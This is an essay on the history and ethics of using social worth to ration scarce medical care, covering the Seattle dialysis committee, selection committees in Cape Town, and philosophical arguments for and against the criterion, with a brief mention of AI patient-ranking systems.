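# Social worth in medical rationing: why it was rejected and what AI triage should learn

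## Scarcity, triage and the reasons for choosing one patient over another

Medical rationing means deciding who gets a beneficial treatment when not everyone who needs it can have it. One possible reason to treat one person before another is social worth, meaning a person's overall value to society (character, achievements, job, family role). A committee in Seattle chose kidney patients partly on this basis in the 1960s. Most medical ethics and organ policy has since rejected the idea, and *Allocating Limited Health Care Resources* (2022), an ethics opinion of the American Medical Association (AMA), rules it out by name. The subject matters again because computer systems now help rank patients, and a ranking can favour socially valued people even though nobody wrote a rule to favour them.

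### Treatments that nobody can share

A health service can split a budget among many patients, but it must give a donor heart to one patient and refuse it to another, who may die as a result. In *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, the bioethicists Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) call such goods indivisible. They conclude that when people cannot have equal amounts of something, treating them equally can only mean giving them equal chances of getting it.

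Some shortages end, as those of insulin, the polio vaccine and the iron lung did once manufacturers met demand. A hospital can add intensive-care beds, but building and staffing them takes time and money, and patients compete for the existing beds meanwhile. The shortage of organs is harder to end. In a 1993 report that forms the background to its ethics opinion, the AMA noted that there would still be too few hearts, livers and kidneys if every potential donor agreed to donate. Refusing to choose between patients doesn't solve the problem, because the treatment then goes to whoever arrives first or has the best connections.

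### Who is eligible, and who is treated

Selection usually happens in two stages. Someone decides which patients are candidates, and then someone, often a different person, chooses among them. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in *Whose Life Should We Save When Technology Is Scarce?*, recommended this division for rare life-saving therapies. A hospital would first screen patients on broad grounds, such as whether the therapy works for patients of their type or whether they belong to the population the hospital serves (an army hospital may turn away college professors). It would then give the remaining candidates points for life expectancy and, openly, for social worth, which covers family role, likely future contributions and past services, and draw lots among the highest scorers.

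American organ transplantation has the same two stages, though different bodies run them. Each transplant programme decides whom to admit to the waiting list, a step called listing. According to *General Considerations in Assessment for Transplant Candidacy* (2021), a white paper from the ethics committee of the national transplant network (OPTN), the programmes set their own medical and non-medical criteria for listing. When an organ becomes available, a computer ranks the listed patients by national rules, and the organ is offered to them in that order.

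The national rules for ranking patients on the transplant waiting list are much stricter about which facts may count than the rules for adding patients to it. The transplant surgeon Delmonico (2013) explained in *International Principles of Deceased Donor Organ Allocation* that the ranking does not distinguish between an unemployed vagrant and the head of a major corporation, and that it ignores whether addiction caused the disease. Before listing a patient, however, a programme may consider whether the patient has stayed off alcohol or drugs for long enough, and may refuse to list one who has not.

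Refusals at the eligibility stage are also easy to miss. *Healthcare Resources, Allocation of* (Kilner, 1995), an encyclopedia entry on choosing patients, gives the example of kidney dialysis in Britain. The government paid for fewer places than there were patients who could benefit by ordinary standards, yet many people maintained that everyone in need got treatment. Supply appeared to match need partly because doctors had tightened the standard of need where places were short. General practitioners also did not refer certain patients to a kidney specialist at all, so those patients never joined a queue.

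### The order of care, and who gets care at all

Triage, from the French *trier* (to sort), means sorting patients by priority for care. In *Triage in Medicine, Part I*, Iserson and Moskop (2007) use the word only when resources are at least modestly scarce, a health worker assesses each patient, and an established system sets the priority. That definition covers both an emergency department on an ordinary day and the aftermath of an earthquake, although a low priority has different consequences for the patient in each.

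Triage in the emergency department sets the order of care. A nurse usually assesses each new arrival briefly and assigns an urgency level. On the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level American scale, levels 1 and 2 are for the most acutely ill, and levels 3 to 5 depend on how many resources a patient will need. There is eventually enough care for everyone, and the less ill wait. Mistakes can still be fatal. Undertriage, or assigning a less urgent level than the patient's condition warrants, might leave someone with a heart attack in the waiting room.

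In a disaster, triage can determine who gets care at all. In the scheme the World Medical Association recommends, a red tag marks patients who can be saved but are in immediate danger, yellow marks urgent cases that can wait a little, and green marks minor injuries. A black tag marks "expectant" patients, whose injuries exceed what the available resources can treat. Some of them might have survived in a well-supplied hospital. Moskop and Iserson (2007), in *Triage in Medicine, Part II*, describe disaster triage as a shift from an individual to a group perspective, in which the triage officer tries to save as many people as possible and may pass over one patient to do so.

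Military surgeons developed triage in steps. Dominique-Jean Larrey, Napoleon's chief surgeon, wrote in his memoirs of the 1812 Russian campaign that the dangerously wounded come first, "without regard to rank or distinction", which excludes social worth. The British naval surgeon John Wilson argued in 1846 for deferring patients whose wounds would probably kill them anyway. Under a surgical manual from the First World War, even a patient whom surgeons could save might have to wait if they could care for a dozen others in the same time.

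In organ allocation, as in disaster triage, some patients go without, but the shortage of organs is constant. Treating the most urgent case first generally saves lives in intensive care, because beds are short only occasionally and the other patients can probably wait. With hearts and livers, according to the AMA report, some people on the list will die whatever the order, so an urgency rule determines which patients survive and does not maximise how many. The problem is less severe for kidneys, since dialysis can keep many patients alive until an organ is available. Even if an urgency rule works well for deciding who is treated first, it therefore needs a separate justification before anyone uses it to decide who lives.

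### Four groups of reasons

Emanuel and Persad (2023) point out in *The shared ethical framework to allocate scarce medical resources* that medical need alone cannot determine which patient to choose, because every candidate has a medical need. Medical facts can show how patients differ, but how much a difference should count is an ethical judgement. The AMA report gave more support to preferring a patient with an 80 percent chance of keeping a transplanted kidney over one with a 10 percent chance than to preferring a patient with a 60 percent chance over one with 40 percent, and it held that small differences should not decide the choice.

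Persad and colleagues sorted the reasons that people have proposed into four categories, with two principles in each:

- Treating people equally. Patients get equal chances through a lottery, or they take their turn on a first-come, first-served basis.
- Favouring the worst off. If the worst off are those in the most danger now, the sickest go first. If they are those who have had the least life so far, the youngest do.
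- Maximising total benefits. The aim may be to save the most lives or the most years of life. These can conflict: one 20-year-old with 60 years ahead outweighs three 70-year-olds with 10 years each if years count (60 against 30), and loses if lives count (one against three).
- Promoting and rewarding social usefulness. Priority goes to people who will be useful in a specific way, or to people who have already been useful or made a sacrifice.

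They left out ability to pay because they did not consider it a plausible option for scarce life-saving care. They also distinguished insufficient principles, which leave out something that matters and can be repaired by adding other principles, from flawed ones, which count something that does not matter and spoil any system that includes them. They concluded that no single principle is enough, which is why real allocation policies nearly always combine several.

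After the COVID-19 pandemic, Emanuel and Persad restated the list as five values: maximising benefits and preventing harm, mitigating disadvantage, equal moral concern, reciprocity and instrumental value. In this version, disadvantage includes poverty and discrimination as well as illness and youth.

Overall social worth is not among the eight principles. The fourth category is the closest to it, and the two are easy to confuse because Persad and colleagues use the phrase "social value" for that category. But they limit the category to people who promote or have promoted some other important value, such as saving lives, and they warn allocators not to enforce "socially conventional, mainstream values".

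### Social worth and the criteria next to it

The AMA report equated social worth with a patient's contribution to society. Kilner defined the criterion as a preference for patients of greatest value to society, by whatever standards the decision makers choose to employ. One committee might go by earnings, another by artistic achievement or the number of children at home, but each would be judging the value of the whole person and giving priority on that basis. A doctor who asks about a patient's job to find out whether the patient has breathed in dust is not making that kind of judgement. The criterion once had considerable support within medicine. In a questionnaire study Kilner published in 1990, 56 percent of the American medical directors who took part gave it some place in choosing patients, compared with 95 percent for medical benefit.

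Four other criteria should be distinguished from social worth. Medical benefit is the health a patient can expect to gain from the treatment, such as survival or added years. Instrumental value is a person's ability to do a specific task that saves others in the present emergency, such as producing a vaccine. Reciprocity gives priority to people who took a risk or made a sacrifice in the past, such as nursing infectious patients or donating an organ. The responsibility criterion gives lower priority to patients whose own conduct contributed to their illness, such as a heavy drinker who needs a new liver.

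Different reasons for choosing between patients can support opposite choices, as an invented case shows. During an epidemic, a hospital has one course of an antiviral drug left, and half a course does nothing. Ruth is 62. She founded a children's charity, raised four children and is probably the best-liked person in town. She is also a retired nurse who went back to work when the epidemic began and caught the infection on the ward. She will never be fit enough to nurse again. Thirty years of smoking have damaged her lungs, and her chance of survival is 5 percent without the drug and 50 percent with it. Daniel is 31, lives alone and has a conviction for fraud. He is the only technician within reach who can repair the hospital's failing oxygen plant, and with the drug he would be back at work in days. His chance of survival is 30 percent without the drug and 90 percent with it.

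| Reason for choosing | Who gets the drug | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Social worth | Ruth | Her charity, family and standing in the town |
| Medical benefit | Daniel | His chance of survival rises by 60 points, hers by 45 |
| Instrumental value | Daniel | Other patients need the oxygen plant |
| Reciprocity | Ruth | She fell ill through nursing others |
| Responsibility criterion | Daniel | Smoking made her illness worse |
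| Sickest first | Ruth | She is likelier to die without the drug |
| Youngest first | Daniel | He has had half as many years |
| Lottery | Either | Each has an equal chance |

Medical benefit here means how much the drug improves a patient's chance of survival, not how high that chance is after treatment. A third patient with a 95 percent chance of survival with or without the drug would have the best prospects but no claim to it based on medical benefit.

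Social worth and instrumental value are easy to confuse, but they favour different people in this case. Daniel's instrumental value depends on one machine and would disappear if a second technician arrived, whereas the town would like Ruth just as much as before. Her nursing is harder to classify because it can support several of the reasons for choosing her. The town admires her partly for it, which is social worth, and she caught the infection through it, which is reciprocity. It would also have given her instrumental value if she had been able to return to the ward next week. Anyone who checks a ranking for judgements of social worth therefore has to find out why a patient's job counted.

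Three kinds of AI system now rank patients. The first is fixed scoring formulas, such as APACHE, which uses laboratory tests and bodily measurements to predict an intensive care patient's risk of death. The second is prediction models trained on past patients' records. The third is large language models, which are trained on text and can answer when asked which of two patients should go first. Anyone can read the weights in a published formula, but when a trained model ranks one patient above another, there may be no written rule that explains why.

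## Judging social worth in practice: the Seattle dialysis committee

The committee that chose kidney patients for dialysis in Seattle in the 1960s had few written rules, and its members worked out their reasons case by case. They described those reasons to a journalist, so the record is unusually full for decisions of this kind.

### One tube and three machines

In dialysis, blood flows out of the body into a machine, where a membrane removes waste and excess fluid, and then returns. The Dutch physician Willem Kolff built the first effective machine around 1940. As Sanford (2009) explains in *What Scribner Wrought*, a legal history of the treatment, each connection to the machine destroyed an artery and a vein. Doctors could therefore use it only for people whose kidneys would probably recover after a few sessions, and permanent kidney failure remained fatal.

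In 1960 Belding Scribner, a kidney specialist at the University of Washington, had the idea of a U-shaped Teflon tube that joined an artery to a vein and stayed in place between dialysis sessions, so that staff could connect the same patient repeatedly. On 9 March a surgeon stitched the first "Scribner shunt" into the forearm of Clyde Shields, a 39-year-old machinist who was close to death. Shields lived another eleven years.

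Patients needed dialysis for life, so each new patient was an open-ended expense. Scribner's team treated four people with research money, but university administrators then resisted admitting more unless someone guaranteed funding for their treatment. Christopher Blagg (1997), a kidney specialist who later ran the Seattle programme, recounts in *The History of Home Hemodialysis* that the doctors responded by setting up a separate centre to test whether dialysis could work outside a hospital ward. The county medical society sponsored the centre, and the Hartford Foundation provided $250,000.

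The Seattle Artificial Kidney Center opened in a basement in January 1962 with three machines, enough to treat about nine patients for two nights a week each. In *They Decide Who Lives, Who Dies*, an article for *Life* magazine, the journalist Shana Alexander (1962) put the cost at $15,000 per patient per year. She wrote that about 100,000 Americans died of kidney failure each year and that only one in 50 of them was a suitable candidate for the treatment.

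### Doctors first, then seven citizens

A candidate had to pass two screens. First, a board of physicians removed anyone medically or psychiatrically unsuitable. According to University of Washington Magazine's *UW dialysis innovation remains a life-saving loophole*, patients had to be between 18 and 45 and free of complications such as diabetes. Nancy Spaeth, who got a place at 19, recalled two days of psychological tests, while her mother had to see social workers and "financial people". If the candidate passed, the file went to the Admissions and Policies Committee with the name blacked out.

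The committee's seven members were a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state government official, a labour leader and a surgeon. The medical society appointed them, and they served unpaid and anonymously. The society's trustees had accepted that the whole community, and not doctors alone, should share the burden of choosing. The committee was also meant to spare doctors from choosing among their own patients. Two kidney specialists briefed the members at their first meeting and told them that there were no guidelines. One of the specialists later said that they had "really dumped it on" the members.

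The members considered a lottery at that first meeting. The surgeon recalled that they seriously discussed drawing straws and that he was almost ready to vote for it. Over the next few meetings they settled on some flat exclusions and kept the remaining choices for themselves:

- Nobody over 45. The doctors recommended this limit because older kidney patients were too likely to develop other serious complications.
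- No children. The doctors feared that the treatment would terrify a child and that the diet might prevent growth. They also thought it a mistake to accept children and then have to refuse parents.
- Only people who lived in Washington State when the trial began, because state taxes had helped pay for the research. One member admitted that this was arbitrary, "but we had to start somewhere". The rule eliminated the very first candidate, a doctor's wife from a neighbouring state.

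The last reason for excluding children was that heads of families should take priority over them. This was a nonmedical judgment, made before the committee had reviewed any cases.

For everyone else, the members drew up a list of factors to weigh: age and sex, marital status and number of dependents, income, net worth, emotional stability (especially the capacity to accept the treatment), education, occupation, past performance and future potential, and the names of possible references. Alexander mentions no weights for these factors. The list also did not specify whether a factor should count for or against a candidate. A large net worth, for example, could be a sign of achievement or a reason to think the family would manage without the patient.

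### Five candidates for two places

Alexander printed one of the committee's discussions, in which members had to fill two places from five candidates. She reconstructed the dialogue from the speakers' memories. She conceded that it might seem stilted but called the dynamics of the debate "wholly accurate". The reconstruction is better evidence of the kinds of reasons members used than of who said what. Some of the argument about savings comes from Sanford's summary of the article.

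| Candidate | What members raised | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Housewife from Walla Walla, two children | Her husband could not afford to move the family to Seattle | Not chosen |
| Chemist | Among the best educated, still working, had provided for his family | Not chosen |
| Small businessman, three children | Active in church work | Chosen |
| Aircraft worker, six children | Already too ill to work, but his employer would help him return | Chosen |
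| Accountant | Much the same as for the chemist | Not chosen |

The doctor advising the committee told the members to treat all five candidates as equally urgent, because none could survive until another place opened. The members therefore could not choose by medical need, so they considered the candidates' lives instead.

Within a few sentences, committee members drew three different conclusions from the businessman's church work. The surgeon took it as a sign of character and moral strength. The housewife added that it would help him meet the demands of the treatment. The lawyer replied that it would also help him endure a lingering death, which was, if anything, a reason to give the place to somebody else. In the previous section's terms, the surgeon was judging social worth and the housewife was predicting medical benefit, both from the same line in the file.

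Savings were also hard to weigh. The housewife argued that if the committee wanted the men with the most potential to serve society, it should consider the chemist and the accountant, who had the best education. The banker countered that both men had provided well for their families, who would not burden the community if they died. The state official said this seemed to penalise the most provident people. The labour leader then raised the children's chances of gaining a stepfather, saying that a widow with three children was more likely to remarry than a very young widow with six. This favoured saving the aircraft worker. The surgeon asked, "How can we possibly be sure of that?"

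After an hour and a half the committee chose the aircraft worker and John Myers, the businessman. Alexander does not say which argument decided it. She noticed that members were weighing both the contribution a man could make if he lived and the burden he would leave behind if he died, and that these two standards could conflict. She advised future candidates to father a great many children, throw away all their money and fall ill in a season with little competition.

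In interviews, the members described very different standards. The lawyer believed in theory that contribution to society should decide, but doubted that a great painting or a symphony would outweigh the needs of a woman with six children. The minister favoured parents of younger children, because older children had already had a parent for longer. The labour leader gave no weight to a man's job, education or wealth. He wanted the candidate least likely to give up, and took religion and a large family as signs of willpower. The banker doubted that he had any right to choose one person over another, and told himself that the committee was picking "guinea pigs" for an experiment.

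They also had little information to judge from. All of it came from each patient's own physician, who, as the state official pointed out, knew that a frank answer might lose the patient a place. Some physicians also wrote better than others. The members had just agreed to hire a social worker, a vocational counsellor and a psychiatrist, but knowing more about a candidate's life could not settle whether having six children should count for more than having a chemistry degree.

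### Who went without

Blagg later estimated, according to University of Washington Magazine, that the committee considered 80 medically suitable cases between 1962 and 1967, accepting 60 and rejecting 20. This is an insider's recollection, not an audit, and it is hard to reconcile with the odds of about one in four that Alexander gave for eligible candidates at the start. The number of places grew over those years, which may explain part of the gap. If the estimate is roughly right, the age limit and medical criteria excluded far more people than the committee did. The estimate does not break down the 20 rejections by sex, race or income, so nobody can use it to check the committee for bias.

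The cost excluded other candidates. Patients had to guarantee $10,000 a year for three years. Sanford describes a 1965 NBC documentary that followed several of them as they tried to raise the money. The town of Shelton held pancake breakfasts and bake sales for a young milkman named Buddy Franklin, who got the money and was then given a place. A Second World War veteran withdrew his application because he would not take charity from his neighbours.

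Personal connections helped at least one patient get dialysis. In 1963 the committee refused a 15-year-old girl because of her age. Her father was a friend of Albert Babb, an engineering professor who was already working with Scribner, and Babb and Scribner decided to build a machine that a single patient could use at home. She began treatment on it in 1964, with her mother's help.

Lay committees were unusual. Physicians dominated the voting at most American centres, and nurses, social workers and psychologists had a vote at only a small minority. Doctors made social judgements too. Nobody knows exactly how the Royal Free Hospital in London picked its first 13 patients, but *Harveian Oration 2025*, a lecture on the history of kidney medicine, describes the later views of Stanley Shaldon, who ran the hospital's early programme. He thought the people best suited to long-term dialysis had a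 stable marriage, their own home, private transport and sufficient income.

Shaldon's list would have favoured much the same people as a test of social worth, though he offered it as a judgement about who could cope. Social worth and ability to cope are hard to separate when treatment depends on a patient's circumstances. Britain relied heavily on home dialysis because it was cheaper, and *Life and Death in a Welfare State* quotes an American analyst who called this a rationing mechanism, since only the "best" patients do well at home. The Seattle centre, short of money, also turned to home dialysis in 1966 and began to require it for every new patient.

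### "A Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys"

The best-known attack on the committee came from David Sanders, a physician, and Jesse Dukeminier, a law professor, in *Medical Advance and Legal Lag*. Sanford dates the article to 1967, but Dukeminier himself dated it to 1968 in *Supplying Organs for Transplantation* (1970), so 1968 is the better date. They thought the *Life* article, and a similar one in *Redbook*, showed "how close to the surface lie the prejudices and mindless clichés" in such discussions. In their view, the committee judged people by middle-class suburban values that would count against creative nonconformists. They wrote that the Pacific Northwest was no place for "a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys".

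Sanders and Dukeminier granted that wide discretion was perhaps justified while dialysis was still experimental. Once the treatment was proven, they argued, justice required an open and fair procedure, and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection might require a more impersonal way of choosing whom to save. They drew an imperfect analogy with the murder trials of shipwreck survivors who had killed others in an overcrowded lifeboat. American courts and commentators had suggested that drawing lots might be acceptable in that situation. English courts had rejected even that and held that everyone should die or be rescued together. Neither position allowed the passengers to compare one another's value. Sanders and Dukeminier did not know which method of selection was best, but they thought any of those they considered was better than judging social worth case by case.

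The sociologist Renée Fox and the historian Judith Swazey gave a fuller account in *The Courage to Fail* (1974). According to Sanford, it has a detailed chapter on the committee, the patients it considered and how it reached decisions. The book also discusses at length what patients and physicians thought about a patient's right to stop dialysis.

In University of Washington Magazine, Blagg acknowledged the charge that middle-class people were selecting people like themselves, and replied that with so little money and so few machines somebody had to choose. That is true, but it doesn't answer Sanders and Dukeminier, who objected to how the committee chose. A better reply is that simple class preference doesn't explain the one discussion in print, in which an aircraft worker who was too ill to work got a place ahead of a chemist and an accountant. Both patients chosen had a family to support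 and a life the members found easy to approve of. A single man with odd habits and no references would have done poorly on all the factors the members listed, and this part of the criticism seems right.

### Argument or money?

The committee stopped choosing patients in 1971 because, according to Blagg, private insurance, state funds and the state's vocational rehabilitation agency could by then pay for every patient whom doctors referred to the centre. Home dialysis had made the money cover more patients, and by 1970 more than 90 percent of dialysis patients in Washington State were treating themselves at home.

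The national solution came a year later. A federal advisory committee had already recommended a publicly funded treatment programme, and kidney specialists and patients lobbied Congress for one. At one hearing, a patient was dialysed in front of the House Ways and Means Committee. The people running the demonstration cut it short when his heart rhythm became dangerous, apparently without the members noticing. The final step was a trade between the two chambers. Sanford quotes a Senate staff member who recalled that Senator Russell Long lost a provision on prescription drugs and, about an hour later, told the House chairman, "you gotta give me the kidneys". President Nixon signed the law on 30 October 1972. It extended Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, to people of any age with permanent kidney failure if they or their parents had a sufficient work record.

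The selection ended because money became available, so neither Seattle nor Congress had to rule on whether social worth was a legitimate reason for choosing patients. Publicity about the committee still helped make the shortage a political issue, and Sanford credits the public dispute over access with inspiring the Medicare coverage. It is unclear how much the dispute mattered compared with the lobbying and Senator Long's bargaining.

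The programme cost far more than Congress had expected, rising from $229 million for about 16,000 patients in 1974 to $23.9 billion for 437,000 patients in 2007. One reason is that doctors considered more kinds of patients suitable once there were enough machines. The apparently medical standard of 1962 had partly been a response to the shortage. In the 1960s federal advisers had expected fewer than 40 new patients a year per million people. By 2009 there were about 400, and their median age was over 64, so the typical new patient would have been much too old for Seattle's rules.

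The argument against social worth had more effect later, when people wrote rules for possible future shortages. In 2009, an ethics subcommittee advising the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention drafted guidance on allocating ventilators in an influenza pandemic. The guidance cited the "public firestorm" over Seattle as a reason not to rank patients by their overall worth to society.

### Selection at a Cape Town hospital

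According to *Challenges in Expanding Access to Dialysis in South Africa*, dialysis began in the country in the 1960s, mainly in "white only" hospitals, and after apartheid the public service still lacked the money to treat more than a fraction of the patients who needed it. At Tygerberg Hospital near Cape Town, a staff committee decided who got a place.

Moosa and Kidd (2006), in *The dangers of rationing dialysis treatment*, reviewed that committee's decisions on 2,442 patients between 1988 and 2003, of whom it refused 52.7 percent. It was most likely to accept patients who were aged 20 to 40, white, employed, married, free of diabetes and living near a dialysis centre. Social factors related to poverty accounted for almost 60 percent of refusals (the abstract has "of patients", but the committee refused only 52.7 percent of patients in total). Moosa and Kidd concluded that socioeconomic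 factors had influenced the decisions more than medical ones.

The racial gap was large. The committee accepted 75 percent of white patients, 44 percent of mixed-race patients and 43 percent of black patients, according to CBHD's *When Will We Ever Learn* (2006), a commentary on the study. On those figures, white patients were about 1.7 times as likely to be accepted as the other groups. The reporter Sheri Fink, who sat in on the committee for ProPublica around 2010, wrote that they had been nearly four times more likely. This common description exaggerates the gap, because only the odds of acceptance were nearly four times as high. The commentary also reports that the committee accepted 55 percent of employed patients and 7 percent of unemployed ones. These numbers are second-hand, and the commentary contradicts the study's own abstract on whether marriage made a difference.

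Rafique Moosa, who led the kidney unit's research, told ProPublica that the committee used to ask of a patient, "of what benefit can he be to the society?" That is a judgement of social worth, but it cannot explain the whole pattern, because some forms of home dialysis are safe only with running water, sanitation and electricity, which the poorest patients often lacked. Acceptance rates alone cannot show how many patients were refused because the committee had a low opinion of the unemployed and how many because their homes might be unsafe for dialysis.

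In 2008 the unit began to use new guidelines it had written with ethicists, lawyers, patients and hospital managers. The main test became suitability for a kidney transplant, which would free the dialysis place for someone else. Refused patients were to get reasons and could appeal. Moosa, Maree and colleagues (2016), in *Use of the 'Accountability for Reasonableness' Approach to Improve Fairness*, followed the next 1,101 patients, up to 2015. The committee accepted only 25.2 percent. Race no longer affected the decision, but patients still had better odds if they were employed, married or better educated, or had more dependent children. Of the 58 patients who appealed, three succeeded.

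Two cases from ProPublica's visit show that the new guidelines only partly removed social worth from the committee's decisions. Karen MacPherson, 43, was a widow with three children and the family's only earner. The old committee might have given that great weight, but the new one refused her because she was obese, which worsened her prospects after a transplant. She died within two weeks of the meeting. The guidelines also plainly excluded a 59-year-old woman with heart failure, but the same committee had recently accepted her because she had worked for years in the hospital's patient-support group. "She's my left and my right hand," the social worker said. The committee's checklist still penalised serious criminal convictions and required a job for the top category, though the guidelines had dropped both. Moosa said that members mentioned these things "more out of habit".

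Later figures from other hospitals look similar. *Disparities in dialysis allocation*, an audit of 564 patients at Groote Schuur Hospital in Cape Town between 2008 and 2012, found that the committee refused 53.9 percent. Unemployment and a poor psychosocial assessment predicted refusal, but race did not. *Transplantation Improves Patient Survival in a PD-first Program in South Africa* (Manning, Freercks and colleagues, 2026) traced 761 patients referred with kidney failure in the Eastern Cape between 2012 and 2020, and found that about 79 percent went untreated. Of the patients the selection committee accepted, 47 percent had jobs, compared with 33 percent of those it refused. These are raw comparisons, and the accepted patients were also younger and healthier. But 423 of the 761 never came before the committee, because their referral papers already showed a reason to exclude them.

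## The arguments for and against social worth

The committees in Seattle and Cape Town judged what patients were worth to society without writing down why that should matter. Philosophers supplied an argument, which treats a scarce therapy as an investment. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Society pays for the treatment, through taxes, research grants and charitable foundations.
2. Whoever pays for a scarce resource may seek a return on it.
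3. Patients differ in how much they will contribute to society, and a careful judge can estimate the differences well enough.
4. Expected contribution should therefore count in deciding who gets the treatment.

In *The Allocation of Exotic Medical Lifesaving Therapy* (1969), Rescher wrote that society is "entitled to look to the probable prospective 'return' on its investment" (quoted in Braio's *Understanding Triage*). Marc Basson, a utilitarian (someone who judges acts by the total good they produce), likewise called life-saving treatments social resources, because governments and foundations mostly pay for them.

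The first premise was broadly true in Seattle, where public money had helped fund the research. The second doesn't specify what the return should be. Taxpayers who fund an ambulance service expect it to take injured people to hospital, and they don't ask the crew to collect the most productive people first. If the return on dialysis is longer and healthier lives, the argument supports choosing patients by medical benefit. Rescher and Basson's argument works only if the return includes what patients later do for other people.

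Basson argued that everyone gains when a community's most productive members survive, including taxpayers who would score badly as candidates. That may be true of low scorers who never fall ill, but those who do will have helped pay for a machine that goes to somebody else, and will not live to benefit from that person's survival.

### Rescher's points and Basson's committee

In Rescher's 1969 scheme, the selectors compare the candidates who have passed the screening stage on five factors:

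- Relative likelihood of success, which favours patients whose condition is reversible and who will not need the treatment for life.
- Life expectancy, including the effect of any other illness.
- Family role, which favours people with many dependents.
- Potential future contributions, judged from talent, training and past record.
- Past services to society.

Rescher suggested giving the two medical factors together the same weight as the three social ones. He wanted the total to guide the selectors without binding them. They would use it to narrow the candidates to a group that was still too large for the available places, but in which there was no major reason to prefer one person to another. A lottery would then decide who in that group got a place.

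Suppose the medical and social factors carry equal weight, with up to 50 points for each. Anna scores 45 on the medical factors and 15 on the social ones, while Ben scores 25 and 45. Ben leads by 70 to 60 although his medical prospects are much worse, and if the cut-off is 65, Anna is excluded from the lottery. The lottery gives equal chances only to people whose combined score, including social worth, is high enough. Rescher included it because he thought every scoring system was imperfect, and because chance would make the outcome easier to bear for the selectors and for those who lost. He rejected a lottery among all the candidates because he thought it would ignore considerations that deserved weight.

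The investment argument does not cover past services, because they bring no further return. Rescher counted them as a matter of justice, even for a patient with nothing more to give. In a later newspaper article, he gave the example of a hospital that owes treatment to a nurse or doctor who worked there for years. Basson counted past contributions only as evidence of future ones. Ruth, the retired nurse in the antiviral example, would therefore earn points for her career from Rescher but not from Basson.

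Basson also had more faith in the judges. He proposed a long-serving committee that would determine what society really needs, which might differ from what the public wants at the moment. It would use economic forecasts and expert testimony, correct for popular prejudice and revise its factors as it learned from its mistakes. He took his starting list from Leo Shatin, whose nine factors include economic productivity, productive years left, society's need for the person's services, and potential contributions to music, painting or poetry. Candidates with roughly equal totals would draw lots. Basson conceded that this would be difficult and uncertain, but argued that the difficulty did not make it impossible.

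### Objections

The ethicist James Childress answered in *Who Shall Live When Not All Can Live?* (1970). In Braio's summary, part of his case disputes the premise that a judge can estimate contributions well enough. Nobody predicts success at college or in a job very accurately, and predicting someone's whole future contribution is harder. Even if people agreed on a list of factors, they would still have to decide how to weigh a promising poet against a dentist. Shatin's list has this weighting problem. Three of its nine factors concern family, dependents or responsibility for others, so a committee that simply added up the scores might count the same children three times.

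Basson answered that the committee would learn, but it could only follow the patients it had accepted. The others would be dead, so no one would find out whether the rejected chemist would have done more for Seattle than the businessman who got his place. A committee could rely on worthless estimates for decades without discovering the problem.

Another objection is that people who judge social worth favor those like themselves. Childress pointed to the middle-class values that critics had found in the Seattle decisions. The AMA's 1993 report argued more generally that any single definition of social worth is suspect in a society with plural values, and that the judgments often reflect the decision makers' own preferences. The report also described how some people had used the criterion to argue for denying care to the old because they no longer contribute, while others had used it to argue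 for putting the young last because they have not yet contributed much. Both arguments ignore the differences within each age group. Many older people, for example, still work.

A more diverse committee would help with this, as would Basson's instruction to correct for prejudice. Neither would fully solve the problem, because members need some standard of worth before they can tell which of their reactions are prejudices.

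Childress's moral objection applies even if the estimates are sound. He accepted that society may pay people unequally for unequal talents, but argued that ranking their lives in the same way reduces them to their social roles and violates an equal right to life. This draws on Immanuel Kant's principle that one must never treat a person merely as a means. The theologian Paul Ramsey took a similar view in *The Patient as Person* (1970). He called life "a value incommensurate with all other", and said nobody may trade it by weighing one man's worth against another's (passage reproduced on a teaching sheet at Sefaria, a library of Jewish texts).

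One obvious reply to the Kantian wording is that a hospital does not use a patient by passing them over. It fails to help one of two people when it could not help both, and some philosophers have concluded that such a choice cannot be unjust. Yarrison (2009), in *Distributive Justice and Patient Selection*, discusses Gregory Vlastos's example of two strangers drowning off a dock and a rescuer who can reach only one. Vlastos held that the rescuer is neither just to the one saved nor unjust to the other. Yarrison answers with a variation in which the rescuer lets one drown because he is German and the rescuer hates Germans. That man had no right to be the one saved, but the rescuer still wronged him by choosing for that reason.

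So a rescuer can wrong someone by choosing for a bad reason, even when one person would have been saved and one would have died in any case. The variation does not show that social contribution is a bad reason. Basson could say that saving a productive person helps many others, whereas hating Germans helps nobody. The two sides disagree about whether benefits to third parties affect a person's claim to be rescued. Childress and Ramsey say they do not, at least in ordinary cases, which is a moral claim that facts about dialysis could not disprove.

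Veatch (1991), in *Equality, Justice, and Rightness in Allocating Health Care*, took a harder line than Childress. He granted that ranking patients by social usefulness might be a reasonable way to do the most good with scarce organs, but denied that it had anything to do with justice. He also held that no amount of social benefit can outweigh a claim of justice. He argued that a society that allows such trade-offs has no principled objection to forcing people into medical experiments whenever enough others would gain. The comparison is strained because a forced experiment harms someone who would otherwise have been left alone, whereas rationing leaves someone untreated whatever the rule.

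The last major objection is about trust. Childress thought a doctor implicitly promises to do everything possible for the patient, and that patients would stop believing this promise if doctors weighed their usefulness. The AMA report warned, without giving evidence, that social worth judgments would destroy public confidence in physicians. The prediction is plausible, and it matters to utilitarians too, because people who avoid doctors lose health, and Basson's calculation should include that loss. Giving the decision to a separate committee reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The Seattle committee, for example, still relied on candidates' own physicians for information about them.

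### If worth could be measured perfectly

Suppose an instrument could predict, without error or prejudice, everything each patient would do if treated. It might show that one patient will write a fine symphony and neglect two children, and that another will be a reliable plumber for 30 years. Somebody would still have to decide which life is worth more to society. The objection about measurement is therefore partly about predicting what patients will do and partly about judging its worth, and better predictions would address only the first part.

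Better data would not answer the objection from equal standing. Ramsey kept his two grounds separate for this reason. He thought that lives are incommensurable, and he also thought that we do not know "how really and truly to estimate a man's social worth". Better data could undermine only the second ground. It might also increase distrust, since a patient with a low, accurate score would have more reason to fear the hospital than one judged by a muddled committee.

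### Are clinical criteria any better?

The argument returned during the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020 the Spanish society of intensive care medicine, SEMICYUC, issued triage recommendations that included a patient's dependents and "social value" among the factors to consider. Members of its committee told the press that a parent of four should come before a single patient. In *Triage during the COVID-19 epidemic in Spain*, Herreros, Gella and Real de Asua (2020) objected that people cannot agree on social value or measure it, that health workers are not trained to judge it, that using it could undermine trust in the profession, and that it easily leads to arbitrary decisions and discrimination. They wanted triage to rely on clinical criteria as far as possible, as Spain's transplant system did.

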